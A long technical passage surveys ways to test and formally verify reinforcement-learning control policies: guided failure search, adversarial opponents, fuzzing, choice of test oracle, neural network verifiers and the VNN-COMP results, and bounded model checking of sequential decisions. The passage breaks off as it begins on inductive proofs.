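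All this assumes that the finished agent fails in much the same ways as its weaker versions. If it has acquired a new fault in poses that earlier versions handled well, the predictor will rate those poses as safe and the search will seldom try them. In the example above, a pose rated at one in 100 million would come up about a hundredth as often as in random testing, and a failure from it would count as 109 failures. Most estimates would therefore be too low, and an occasional one would be far too high.

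Uesato and colleagues reduced this danger by designing the humanoid predictor to give higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in the training record. They also suggested running random testing alongside, which at most doubles the amount of testing. They could confirm that their estimates were accurate because they had measured the true failure rate in 20 million random humanoid episodes, which nobody could do with a physical robot.

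### Training an opponent to cause the failure

A tester can also control part of the environment throughout an episode, instead of only at the start. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, did this with two simulated cars on a straight highway. The agent under test drove the car behind and tried to stay two seconds back. An opponent trained by reinforcement learning drove the car in front and chose its acceleration every 40 milliseconds. The opponent's reward was one divided by the gap in seconds, capped at 100, so it rose as the cars came closer. The researchers restricted the opponent's speed and acceleration to keep its driving plausible.

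The opponents attacked two followers, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating examples of driving. In 100,000 episodes of up to five minutes, they caused 11,243 collisions, 11,227 with the imitation-trained follower and 16 with the one trained by reinforcement learning. In earlier tests, ten hours of simulated driving behind a car that followed hand-designed manoeuvres had produced no collisions with either follower, and the imitation-trained one had looked safer.

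The collisions also exposed a fault in the imitation-trained follower, which kept accelerating whenever the gap was longer than two seconds, even if the car in front was braking hard. The opponents learned to open a gap, wait for the follower to speed up and then brake. Each opponent tended to settle on one way of doing this, and opponents from different training runs settled on different ones, so a tester needs several opponents. The number of collisions is a poor guide to how often the follower would crash in ordinary traffic, because an opponent keeps repeating a trick that works.

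Kuutti and colleagues describe adaptive stress testing, which controls the movements of pedestrians and the noise in the car's observations to find the most likely events that end in a collision. This should favour realistic accidents. However, the pedestrian would have been at fault in most of the collisions it found, and the system tested was a simple set of rules rather than a neural network.

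### Fuzzing and genetic search

Fuzzing, a common way to test ordinary software, makes small random changes to an input, keeps the changed inputs that look promising, and changes those again. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) adapts this method to agents that make sequences of decisions. It changes only the starting state, such as the positions of 100 vehicles in a simulated town, because a change halfway through a run could create an impossible series of events.

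The testing tool MDPFuzz picks a stored starting state, favouring states where a slight change greatly affects the agent's return. It alters the state at random, runs the agent and records any crash. If there is no crash, it stores the altered state when the return has fallen or when the run passed through an unfamiliar sequence of states. A statistical model of earlier runs measures how unfamiliar the sequence is. In 12 hours, the tool found on average 162 crashes in about 3,500 runs of a driving agent trained by reinforcement learning. It also found 136 crashes in about 161,500 runs of ACAS Xu, a set of neural networks that tell an aircraft how to avoid others.

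Pang and colleagues reported that the measure of unfamiliarity helped find more crashes. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) found serious bugs in the original code, one of which stored a run's final state instead of its initial state. After they corrected the bugs, a simpler fuzzer without the measure found more faults on three of the four tasks they reran.

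They then rewrote both programs from scratch and gave each 5,000 tests on seven tasks. The simpler fuzzer found at least as many faults as MDPFuzz on all seven. It took less than half as long on most of them, because MDPFuzz spent more time measuring unfamiliarity than running the agent. Both fuzzers beat random testing on every task except landing a spacecraft, where they equalled it. The agent failed that task from about 0.5 per cent of starts, the lowest failure rate of the seven.

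A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, combines and alters the most promising, and repeats this over several generations. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a tool that uses a genetic algorithm with whole episodes as the candidates. A classifier trained on earlier episodes estimates how likely a new one is to contain a fault, and this estimate helps guide the search.

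The researchers tried STARLA on two small standard problems. In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. With 5,441 episodes, STARLA found 2,367 faulty ones and random testing found 1,789. In Mountain Car, the agent has to rock an underpowered car out of a valley. With 2,948 episodes, STARLA found 466 faulty ones and random testing found 390. These agents were poor enough to fail often, and a third of the random Cart-Pole episodes contained a fault, so the experiment does not show whether STARLA can find rare faults.

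A second program can also turn the faulty episodes STARLA finds into rules that an engineer can read. One rule described a cart close to the right-hand end of its track with the pole leaning steeply to the right. The agent could keep the pole from falling only by pushing the cart further right, off the track.

Genetic searches need many runs, which is a problem if the simulator is slow. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a method that replaces many of the runs with predictions from faster models of the simulator, each covering one promising group of test cases.

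### Guided search against random testing

Random testing can do surprisingly well when each method gets the same amount of time. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing, giving each method five 12-hour runs on each of three tasks. An updated version of MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task, but random testing came second on the two simpler ones, Mountain Car and a two-legged walking robot. On the robot, the updated MDPFuzz found 11,945 crashes and random testing found 8,026.

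Speed explains much of this. Random testing completed about 445,000 runs of the walking robot. A fuzzer called SeqDivFuzz, which checks during each run whether that run resembles earlier ones, completed about 7,400 and found 97 crashes. CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, is so slow that every method completed only around 2,000 runs, and choosing good starting points mattered more. MDPFuzz found an average of 291 crashes there, compared with 157 for random testing, although its total varied widely between repetitions.

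A high crash count can include many versions of the same fault, because Kang and colleagues counted two crashes as different if either the starting state or the path to the crash differed. When they grouped the CARLA crashes by the agent's behaviour, those found by MDPFuzz fell into only two groups, while those found by random testing fell into about six. The methods also found failures from almost entirely different starting states, so using several methods would cover more than running the most productive fuzzer for longer.

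The agents in that comparison failed 1 to 7 per cent of random tests. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) chose agents that failed less than 0.3 per cent and counted the tests needed to find a first failure. Their method, Prior Random Testing, ignores the reward. A person first picks the starting states they expect to be hardest, such as a pole that is already swinging quickly. The method tests those states, then spreads its later tests as evenly as possible over the rest. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions and excludes MDPFuzz's 2,000 preparatory runs.

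| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Tests to first failure: random testing | MDPFuzz | Prior Random Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 226 | 492 | 2,341 | 63 |
| Spacecraft landing | 164 | 533 | 616 | 70 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 2,177 | 96 | 444 |
| Walking humanoid | 112 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 525 |

MDPFuzz did worst where the reward was least informative. Every successful Cart-Pole run earns 500, so MDPFuzz could not use the reward to tell which successes were nearly failures. In the landing task, some starts that the agent handled safely earned low rewards, which diverted the search from the real failures. In Mountain Car, however, low rewards surrounded the failures, and following them took MDPFuzz straight to the failures.

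Random testing needed two to eight times as many tests as Prior Random Testing. The advantage of Prior Random Testing depends on the person's guess, which was slightly off for Mountain Car. On the humanoid, its lead over two of the other guided methods could be due to chance. Uesato and colleagues achieved a far larger saving, 3,100-fold, though on different agents. Their method needs the agent's training record, which an outside tester may not have, whereas Prior Random Testing needs only a description of the task.

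### Deciding what counts as a failure

All of these counts depend on the test oracle, the rule that decides whether a run is a failure. The agent's return is an unreliable oracle, though a convenient one because the environment already calculates it. Zolfagharian and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that ignores stop signs and earns more because it arrives sooner. A car that drives along a highway at 25 miles an hour earns little but hits nothing. A search for low returns would find the slow car and might miss the one that ignores stop signs.

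Researchers choose different oracles even for the same task. Zolfagharian and colleagues count a Cart-Pole run as faulty only if the cart leaves the track, which could cause damage, and treat a fallen pole as normal. Lin and colleagues count both as failures. An agent that behaves the same way in both studies could therefore have a high failure rate in one and a low rate in the other.

Strange actions are also an unreliable sign of danger. Pang and colleagues forced a driving agent to steer fully left or right in randomly chosen frames. In 1,000 ten-second runs, forcing 1 per cent of frames caused no collisions, and forcing half of the frames caused a collision in only 11.5 per cent of runs. A good driving agent recovers from most odd decisions, so their oracle counts only crashes.

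That would be too lenient for Aurora, which cannot collide with anything. A single unwarranted rate cut hardly changes the total return, so a tester needs a rule about the action itself to detect it.

Some failures are not evidence of a fault in the policy, because no policy could have avoided them. If a simulator starts a car at full speed a metre from a wall, the car will hit the wall whatever the agent does. Pang and colleagues therefore count a crash only if the best possible policy would have avoided it, and they restrict the starting states to those from which a crash is avoidable. In the driving tests, for example, the agent's car starts at rest and the simulator rejects impossible positions. Uesato and colleagues took their humanoid's starting poses from runs in which another agent had stayed upright.

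Kang and colleagues checked each crash by running a second, independently trained agent from the same starting state. They counted the crash only if the second agent succeeded. In a simulator without randomness, this proves that the crash was avoidable. But the check also excludes avoidable crashes when both agents fail, and in CARLA the second agent failed in 2.5 per cent of random tests. Mazouni and Gotlieb also know of no way to control all of CARLA's randomness, so the second agent might succeed there because the traffic moved differently.

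Even if the car under test could have avoided a crash, another driver may be at fault. Kuutti and colleagues describe an earlier opponent, trained without limits on its driving, that rammed the car under test from behind at high speed. They put their own opponent in front and restricted its braking and speed so that the car under test would be at fault in a crash. A driver who runs into the car ahead is usually to blame.

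### When a search finds nothing

The $3/N$ bound applies when random testing finds no failures, but only for the conditions sampled and the failures the oracle can recognise. It does not apply when a guided search finds no failures, because the search tries some starting conditions less often than they occur in use.

With importance sampling, a tester can calculate how much weaker the bound becomes. If no failure could count as more than $w$ failures, the search tries every kind of start at least $1/w$ times as often as random testing would, and $N$ runs without a failure put the failure rate below about $3w/N$. In the example with awkward poses, $w$ was 1.09, so the bound was only about 9% higher than with random testing. If the predictor had rated some poses at one in 100 million, $w$ would have been about 109, and the tester would have needed about a hundred times as many clean runs for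 the same bound.

Fuzzers and trained opponents provide no such weights. When Kuutti and colleagues let the car in front drive at 17 to 35 metres per second, the opponents eventually made the follower trained by reinforcement learning crash, but the first collision came, on average, at episode 2,451 of a 2,500-episode training run. Had the researchers stopped at 2,400, they might have reported that this follower never crashed at those speeds. At 17 to 30 metres per second, the range in which the follower had been trained, the opponents caused no collisions in 12,500 episodes. That may mean the follower is safe in that range, or that the opponents needed more training.

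Lin and colleagues tested the Mountain Car agent with G-Model, which uses a generative neural network to produce starting states. In 19 of 20 attempts, G-Model ran 100,000 tests without finding any of the agent's failures. G-Model tends to concentrate on the edges of the range of starting states, and this agent's failures lay nearer the middle. A tester who applied the $3/N$ rule to one of those 19 attempts would have put the failure rate below 3 in 100,000, although random testing had found 56.

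## Proving a property of a single decision

Failures may exist even if a search finds none. For one decision at a time, a verifier can often determine whether any input in a given range leads to an output that the designers have ruled out. It needs the policy's network but no simulator.

### The verification query

A query consists of a network $N$, a condition $P$ on its inputs and a condition $Q$ that describes the unsafe outputs. The verifier has to decide whether there is an input $x$ such that

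$$P(x) \ \text{ and } \ Q(N(x)).$$

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard names for the verifier's two answers. SAT, short for "satisfiable", means that some input satisfies $P$ and produces an output that satisfies $Q$. The verifier returns that input as a counterexample. UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the property holds for every input that satisfies $P$. For Aurora, $P$ might require all 30 inputs to lie in the excellent range, and $Q$ might require a negative output. UNSAT would then prove that Aurora never lowers its rate in those conditions.

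$Q$ describes what must not happen, so it is easy to write the wrong way round. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that must not drive forward when an obstacle is straight ahead. Its network scores three actions, forward ($y_0$), left ($y_1$) and right ($y_2$), and the robot takes the one with the highest score. Their unsafe condition is $\max(y_1, y_2) > y_0$, which holds when the robot turns. A verifier using it would report a violation for a robot that avoids the obstacle and certify as safe one that always hits it. The correct condition is $y_0 \ge \max(y_1, y_2)$.

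Corsi and colleagues used such queries to check agents that had done well in tests. They trained more than 250 agents to cross a simple two-dimensional world without hitting anything, and picked the five best. These reached their target in 91 to 97 per cent of runs and had no collisions in 100 random trials. Verification found inputs that would make each of the five steer into a wall. By the $3/N$ rule, 100 trials without a collision only put the collision rate below 3 per cent, and a separate measurement gave rates between 0.21 and 0.62 per cent. None of the hundreds of trained agents the researchers analysed was safe over the whole range of inputs.

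A counterexample of this kind may be an input that the agent would never meet in use. To check whether the agent could meet it, a verifier also needs a model of how the environment responds to a series of decisions.

### Splitting each ReLU into two cases

Without ReLUs, a network would be a single linear formula, however many layers it had. A ReLU with input $z$ outputs $z$ if $z \ge 0$ and 0 if $z \le 0$. Once the solver has chosen one of these cases for every neuron, the whole network is linear over the region of inputs where those cases hold, and linear inequalities describe that region. If $P$ and $Q$ are also linear, linear programming can quickly determine whether the region contains a counterexample.

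The difficulty is the number of combinations. A network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$, so the versions of Aurora with 48 hidden neurons have up to 281 trillion. At a million combinations a second, checking them all would take about nine years.

Solvers avoid most of this work because many neurons are stable, which means that their input has the same sign for every network input in the query. A stable neuron, such as one whose input always lies between 0.2 and 3, needs no split, so only unstable neurons double the number of cases.

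Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, also puts off splitting the unstable neurons for as long as it can. It treats the input $z$ and output $y$ of each ReLU as separate variables and at first ignores the rule that connects them. It finds values that satisfy all the linear conditions, then looks for a neuron whose values break the rule, such as $z = -2$ and $y = 1$. It changes one of the two values to repair that neuron, fixes any linear conditions this breaks, and repeats the process. If the values satisfy every rule and linear condition at once, they are a counterexample. If the same neuron keeps needing repair, Reluplex splits it into its two cases and examines each separately. When the linear conditions of a case have no solution, Reluplex discards that case and every combination that contains it. Marabou, the successor that Corsi and colleagues used, works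 the same way but with tighter limits on each neuron, and it can divide the cases among several processors.

Another solver, NeuralSAT, records conflicts between neuron states so that it doesn't check them again. For example, if it finds that neuron 3 cannot be positive while neuron 7 is negative, it skips every combination containing that pair, which is a quarter of the total.

The amount of work therefore depends on how many neurons are unstable, which can differ between two networks that compute the same function. A program called ReluSplitter makes test problems for verifiers by rewriting a network so that it has more unstable neurons but the same outputs, which makes the same property harder to prove.

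### NP-completeness and the refuted hypothesis

No known method is fast on every network, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt that such a method exists. As Corsi and colleagues note, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verification is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Verification is in NP because linear programming can find the counterexample once it is given the right case for each ReLU. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be translated into a verification query.

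One such problem is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies every clause in a formula, where each clause has a form such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$". To turn this into a network, write 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - c)$$

outputs 1 if that clause is false and 0 otherwise, so adding up one such neuron per clause gives the number of false clauses. Fractions such as 0.5 would be meaningless, so each variable $x$ also gets the expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Now define an output as unsafe if both totals are zero. A counterexample exists exactly when some choice satisfies the formula, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

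This translation is also useful for checking verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 networks built from random formulas of up to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable. The correct answers are known in advance, so any wrong answer can be detected. Four of the 13 competing tools got all 100 right.

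P versus NP is the question of whether the problems in NP have fast solutions. Until October 2026 many researchers assumed something stronger than a negative answer, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that solving 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant $c$ above zero. Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, called exponential difficulty of this sort a reasonable conjecture. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$, and OpenAI announced its own refutation the same week. P versus NP remains open because such a running time can still be enormous. With 10,000 variables, for example, $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

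Verification is still NP-complete, because the translation from 3-SAT never used the hypothesis. But the refutation undermines any claim that verification must take exponential time in the number of neurons. The translation previously supported such a claim because it needs only one neuron per clause and two per variable, and for this argument the number of clauses can be kept proportional to the number of variables. A verifier whose exponent grew more slowly than the number of neurons would therefore have given a 3-SAT algorithm that the hypothesis ruled out. Since such algorithms do exist, the argument no longer supports the claim.

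However, the refutation has not given anyone a faster verifier, because the translation turns 3-SAT into verification and not the reverse. The new algorithms also have no practical use at present. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

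### Calculating limits on the output

Instead of searching for a counterexample, a verifier can calculate limits that the output cannot exceed. Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The property to prove is $y \le 1.5$. It holds because $y$ is the absolute value of $x$, which never exceeds 1.

The simplest method, interval bounds, computes the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron, layer by layer. Both neurons here have inputs between −1 and 1, so their outputs lie between 0 and 1. The method therefore bounds their sum by $[0, 2]$, which is too loose to prove the property. The sum cannot reach 2, because $x$ would have to be 1 and −1 at once, but the method bounds each neuron separately and so cannot rule this out.

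Splitting the input range at zero gives tighter bounds. For $x$ in $[0, 1]$, the first neuron's output lies in $[0, 1]$ and the second's is 0, so $y$ lies in $[0, 1]$. For $x$ in $[-1, 0]$, the first neuron's output is 0 and the second's lies in $[0, 1]$, so $y$ again lies in $[0, 1]$. Since $y$ stays below 1.5 in both halves, the property holds for the whole range.

In general, limits of this kind can lead to any of three conclusions. Suppose that a negative output is unsafe for Aurora:

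- If the limits are 0.1 and 0.6, they lie wholly outside the unsafe set, and the property is proved.
- If they are −0.6 and −0.1, they lie wholly inside it, and every input in the range violates the property.
- If they are −0.2 and 0.9, they overlap the unsafe set only in part, and nothing follows.

Marzari and colleagues define a violation in this setting as limits that lie wholly inside the unsafe set. Such limits are enough to prove a violation, but most violations do not meet this definition. If Aurora's real outputs ran from −0.1 to 0.6, some inputs would break the property, but any correct limits would have to include 0.6 and so could not lie wholly inside the unsafe set. A verifier that took the definition literally and reported every other case as safe would be unsound.

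### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

Better limits come from keeping track of how each neuron depends on the input. Suppose a ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive. Its graph is flat up to zero and then rises. A straight line that joins its two ends lies above the graph, and any line through the origin with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 lies below it:

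$$\alpha z \ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ \le\ \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

Replacing the ReLU with these two lines is called linear relaxation. In the example above, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so the upper lines for the two neurons are $(x+1)/2$ and $(-x+1)/2$. Their sum is 1 because the terms in $x$ cancel. This proves $y \le 1$ without any splitting.

The lower limit depends on the choice of slopes. With a slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the calculation gives $y \ge x$, which allows values down to −1. With a slope of one half for both, the terms cancel again and give $y \ge 0$, the best possible limit. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a correct limit, so a verifier can try several and keep the best. α,β-CROWN, a tool developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, adjusts the slopes step by step, much as training adjusts weights. The α in its name stands for these slopes.

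Even the best linear bounds on each neuron leave some error. The output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is always zero, but for $x$ between −1 and 1 the relaxation only bounds it between −0.5 and 0.5, because it treats the error in each neuron as independent. Splitting the input range at zero makes both neurons linear on each side, which gives exactly zero. In a deep network, these errors build up from layer to layer.

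Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier calculates limits for the whole input range and stops if they prove the property. If they don't, it splits the problem in two, calculates new limits for each part, sets aside the parts it has proved, and splits the rest again. It also tests particular inputs as it goes, since a single real counterexample ends the search. If it splits neurons, the process must finish eventually, because once every neuron is fixed to one case, the network is linear and linear programming can give an exact answer.

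The verifier can split either the inputs or the neurons. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 smaller boxes, but doing so for Aurora's 30 inputs would produce about a billion. Splitting inputs therefore suits networks with few inputs, and splitting unstable neurons is usually better for others. α,β-CROWN uses the information from a neuron split efficiently. On the side where a neuron's input $z$ is at least zero, subtracting $\beta z$ from the output can only lower it, for any $\beta \ge 0$. A lower limit on the reduced output is therefore also a lower limit on the real one, and the verifier can adjust β, like α, to make that limit as high as possible. The calculations mostly multiply large tables of numbers, so a graphics processor can work on many parts at once.

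None of this removes the exponential worst case. When the researcher Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, it failed to finish 2,994 of them. For one of the six networks, it failed to finish 14 per cent of the queries.

### ACAS Xu

The best-known test case in the field is ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another comes near. Papers on verified reinforcement learning often include it, but its networks did not learn by trial and error. Engineers first used a mathematical model of encounters between aircraft to compute a very large table of scores for each possible piece of advice. They then trained neural networks, using the table as labelled examples, to reproduce the scores in far less memory. The networks still define a policy, so the same queries apply to them.

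There are 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. The five inputs describe the position, direction and speed of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for the possible advice, which ranges from "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, to a strong turn left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. In one property, the input condition $P$ is that another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one, and the unsafe condition $Q$ is that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

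Researchers check four such properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. When Katz and colleagues first worked on them, a query took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, each query had a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools answered all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of the proofs.

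The competition also shows how much of this success comes from branching. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple, which looks for a counterexample and calculates bounds by linear relaxation but does not branch, answered 92 of the 186.

### The verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost, with the same networks, properties and time limits. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time carries no penalty. Guessing therefore improves a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than about 94 per cent of the time.

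α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. In 2026 it answered 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main part of the competition. Second place, with 3,108, went to Vibecheck, a new verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI system, Claude Code, write over two months. The leading tools in both years used linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors.

The table shows four sets of queries about control. The 2025 figures come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Not every tool entered every set.

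| Subject of the queries | Parameters per network | Inputs | Queries | Tools that answered all in 2025 (of 7) | In 2026 (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 3 | 3 |
| Steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 6 | 9 |
| Safety certificates for nine control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Stability of a small drone | 275 | 6 | 80 | 1 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN answered every query in the table in both years. For most tools the smallest networks were the hardest. Apart from the two that answered all 80 queries about the drone in 2026, no tool answered more than nine. The queries about safety certificates are demanding because the property has to hold over the entire range of states, and the network under test includes the controller, the physics and the safety condition all in one. By contrast, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier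 with 138 million parameters in 2026. Some of those properties concerned changes to a single pixel.

A small network can still be hard to verify. On two small transformer image classifiers, with about 70,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of 200 queries. Transformers multiply values together and use other curved functions, which straight lines fit less well than they fit a ReLU.

These results are less relevant to reinforcement learning than the word "control" suggests. The drone's controller, for instance, was trained together with a proof of its stability. The set closest to Aurora covers networks for computer systems, including some that choose the quality of streamed video. α,β-CROWN answered all 194 queries in that set in both years, while PyRAT, a French verifier, improved from 40 to 163.

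### Wrong verdicts and rounding errors

Verifiers can have bugs too. In 2026 the organisers recorded wrong results from eight of the 13 tools in the main part of the competition. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58, while α,β-CROWN had one and Vibecheck none. These figures include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer blamed a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples, a less serious fault than declaring an unsafe network safe.

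False proofs are harder to detect. The organisers usually don't know the correct answer, so they treat a proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. In 2026 the tool ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. No other tool refuted them, but the designers of that query set had filtered out properties with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound tools. ACT's proofs may all be correct, or some may be false with counterexamples that no other tool could find.

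The most instructive errors in 2025 came from SobolBox, which estimates the range of outputs by sampling inputs. Its developer describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". On 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers, it reported 816 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647 of the properties. At least 383 queries must therefore have received both a proof and a counterexample. Sampling, like testing, can miss the inputs that violate a property.

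The number of those verdicts counted as wrong depended on the organisers' rule for accepting counterexamples. They counted 21 of SobolBox's proofs as wrong when a counterexample had to break the property exactly on their own computers, and 403 when it only had to come within a millionth of breaking it.

Such a small margin matters because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format can't hold the last digit. Subtracting 100 million then leaves 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 leaves 1. Different processors add up a neuron's inputs in different orders. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, a problem that had gone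 unnoticed in earlier competitions.

Rounding also affected a set of queries that the α,β-CROWN team had designed to expose unsound verifiers by hiding counterexamples where the usual searches miss them. In 2025, α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to all 50 properties. NeuralSAT reported proofs of 12 of them, and CORA, a tool from Munich, reported proofs of 18. Under the exact rule, all three tools received full credit for these contradictory answers. With the margin of a millionth, all 30 proofs counted as wrong.

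The organisers tightened the rules for 2026. A counterexample's inputs must now satisfy the input condition exactly, and the organisers recompute its output with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the unsafe set by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof, so contradictory answers can both stand. Of 50 queries about a car's cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported counterexamples to 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one query received both answers, and no tool lost points for it.

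A verifier can protect its own calculations from rounding errors by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, so that the true value stays between them. PyRAT does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. But most verifiers analyse an ideal network with exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its calculations. An engineer can allow for this by proving a slightly stronger property than the one needed. If rounding can shift an output by at most 0.0001, a proof that the ideal output is always above 0.0001 also shows that the real one is always above zero.

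How much a tiny error in the output matters depends on the agent. If Aurora's output is −0.0001 when it should be zero, the sending rate falls by 0.00025 per cent, which no user would notice. In ACAS Xu, two pieces of advice can have almost equal scores, so an error of that size could change "clear of conflict" into a turn or the reverse.

Bugs in the verifiers need a different remedy. Ladner and colleagues suggest, as a long-term goal, requiring every verifier to produce a written proof with each "UNSAT" verdict. A much simpler program could then check each step, making the proof as easy to confirm as a counterexample.

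## Proving behaviour over a sequence of decisions

One rate cut on an excellent network does Aurora almost no harm, but if the cuts continue, the sender ends up at its minimum rate. A verifier cannot distinguish these two cases by checking a single decision. It needs a rule for which inputs can follow which, and it has to trace the neural network through several decisions in a row.

### States and transitions

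Model checking is an established way of proving facts about systems that run step by step, such as computer chips. Eliyahu and colleagues adapted it to trained agents in a tool called whiRL. The user describes the agent and its environment as a transition system, which has four parts:

- The states are the possible inputs to the network. For Aurora, a state is a list of 30 numbers, each within set limits.
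- A condition $I(x)$ picks out the initial states, where a run can begin.
- The transition relation $T(x, x')$ is true if state $x'$ can come directly after state $x$.
- A condition $B(x)$ marks the bad states for a safety property, or $G(x)$ marks the good states for a liveness property.

The network always gives the same output for the same input, so $B$ and $G$ can refer to the action as well as the readings. For example, a state is bad if the readings are excellent and the output is negative.

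The transition relation is the hardest part to write because the Internet's response is unpredictable, so Eliyahu and colleagues used an over-approximation. Aurora's state holds its last ten sets of readings. At each step, the oldest set drops out, the other nine move along one place, and a new set enters. The transition relation fixes the nine remaining sets and lets the new one take any values within the limits.

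A run breaks a safety property if it reaches a bad state. For a liveness property, whiRL looks for a loop that contains no good state. A run could also continue forever without a good state and without repeating itself, but whiRL cannot find such violations.

Aurora has to cope with any starting state, since a route can change or another sender can join at any moment. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore treated every state as initial. A safety property then fails exactly when a bad state exists, because a run can start there, and a single-decision query can check for such a state. Only the liveness properties need queries over longer runs.

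### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking looks for a violation in runs of a fixed length, $k$ states. For a safety property, the verifier searches for states $x_1, \dots, x_k$ such that

$$I(x_1)\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(x_i, x_{i+1})\ \wedge\ \bigvee_{i=1}^{k} B(x_i).$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and $\vee$ means "or". The run must start in an initial state, every step must be possible, and at least one state must be bad. For a liveness property, the last condition is instead that no state is good and the run loops back to an earlier state.

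A verifier for neural networks accepts one network and one set of inputs. To check a run of $k$ states, whiRL therefore places $k$ copies of the agent's network side by side and treats them as a single large network. Each copy receives one state of the run, and the input condition contains the rules that link each state to the one before. The result is an ordinary query, which whiRL passes to the solver Marabou.

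The computation required grows quickly with $k$. Aurora has 48 ReLUs, so eight copies of the network have 384, and the largest possible number of cases rises from $2^{48}$ to $2^{384}$, or about $4 \times 10^{115}$. The solver can skip most of these cases, but each extra step still adds 48 neurons that might need splitting.

The sliding window makes the search smaller because neighbouring states share nine of their ten sets of past readings. The first state needs 30 numbers and each later one adds three, so eight states have 51 inputs in total, compared with 240 if they were unrelated.

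Restricting the search to loops shrinks it further. If Aurora alternates between two states, its history must alternate between two sets of three readings, so six numbers describe the whole loop. On an excellent network the sending ratio is always 1, which leaves four numbers to choose.

Some agents have an input that prevents loops. Pensieve, an agent that chooses the resolution of streamed video, receives the number of pieces left to download. This number falls at every step, so no state can recur. For such agents, Eliyahu and colleagues did not require a loop and searched for a run in which no state after a certain point is good. Such a run violates a requirement they call bounded liveness.

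If the solver finds a run, the property is false, provided that the environment can respond as the run requires. If the solver proves that no such run exists, the property might still fail in a longer one. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest starting with a small $k$ and raising it as time allows, but this search cannot prove the property for runs of every length, whatever the value of $k$.

### Induction and invariants

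Proofs for runs of every length use a different kind of query. Suppose a counter holds a non-negative whole number, starting at 0 and rising by 2 at each step, and the bad state is 7. Bounded model checking with $k = 4$ confirms that 0, 2, 4 and 6 are not 7, but it does not check later values.

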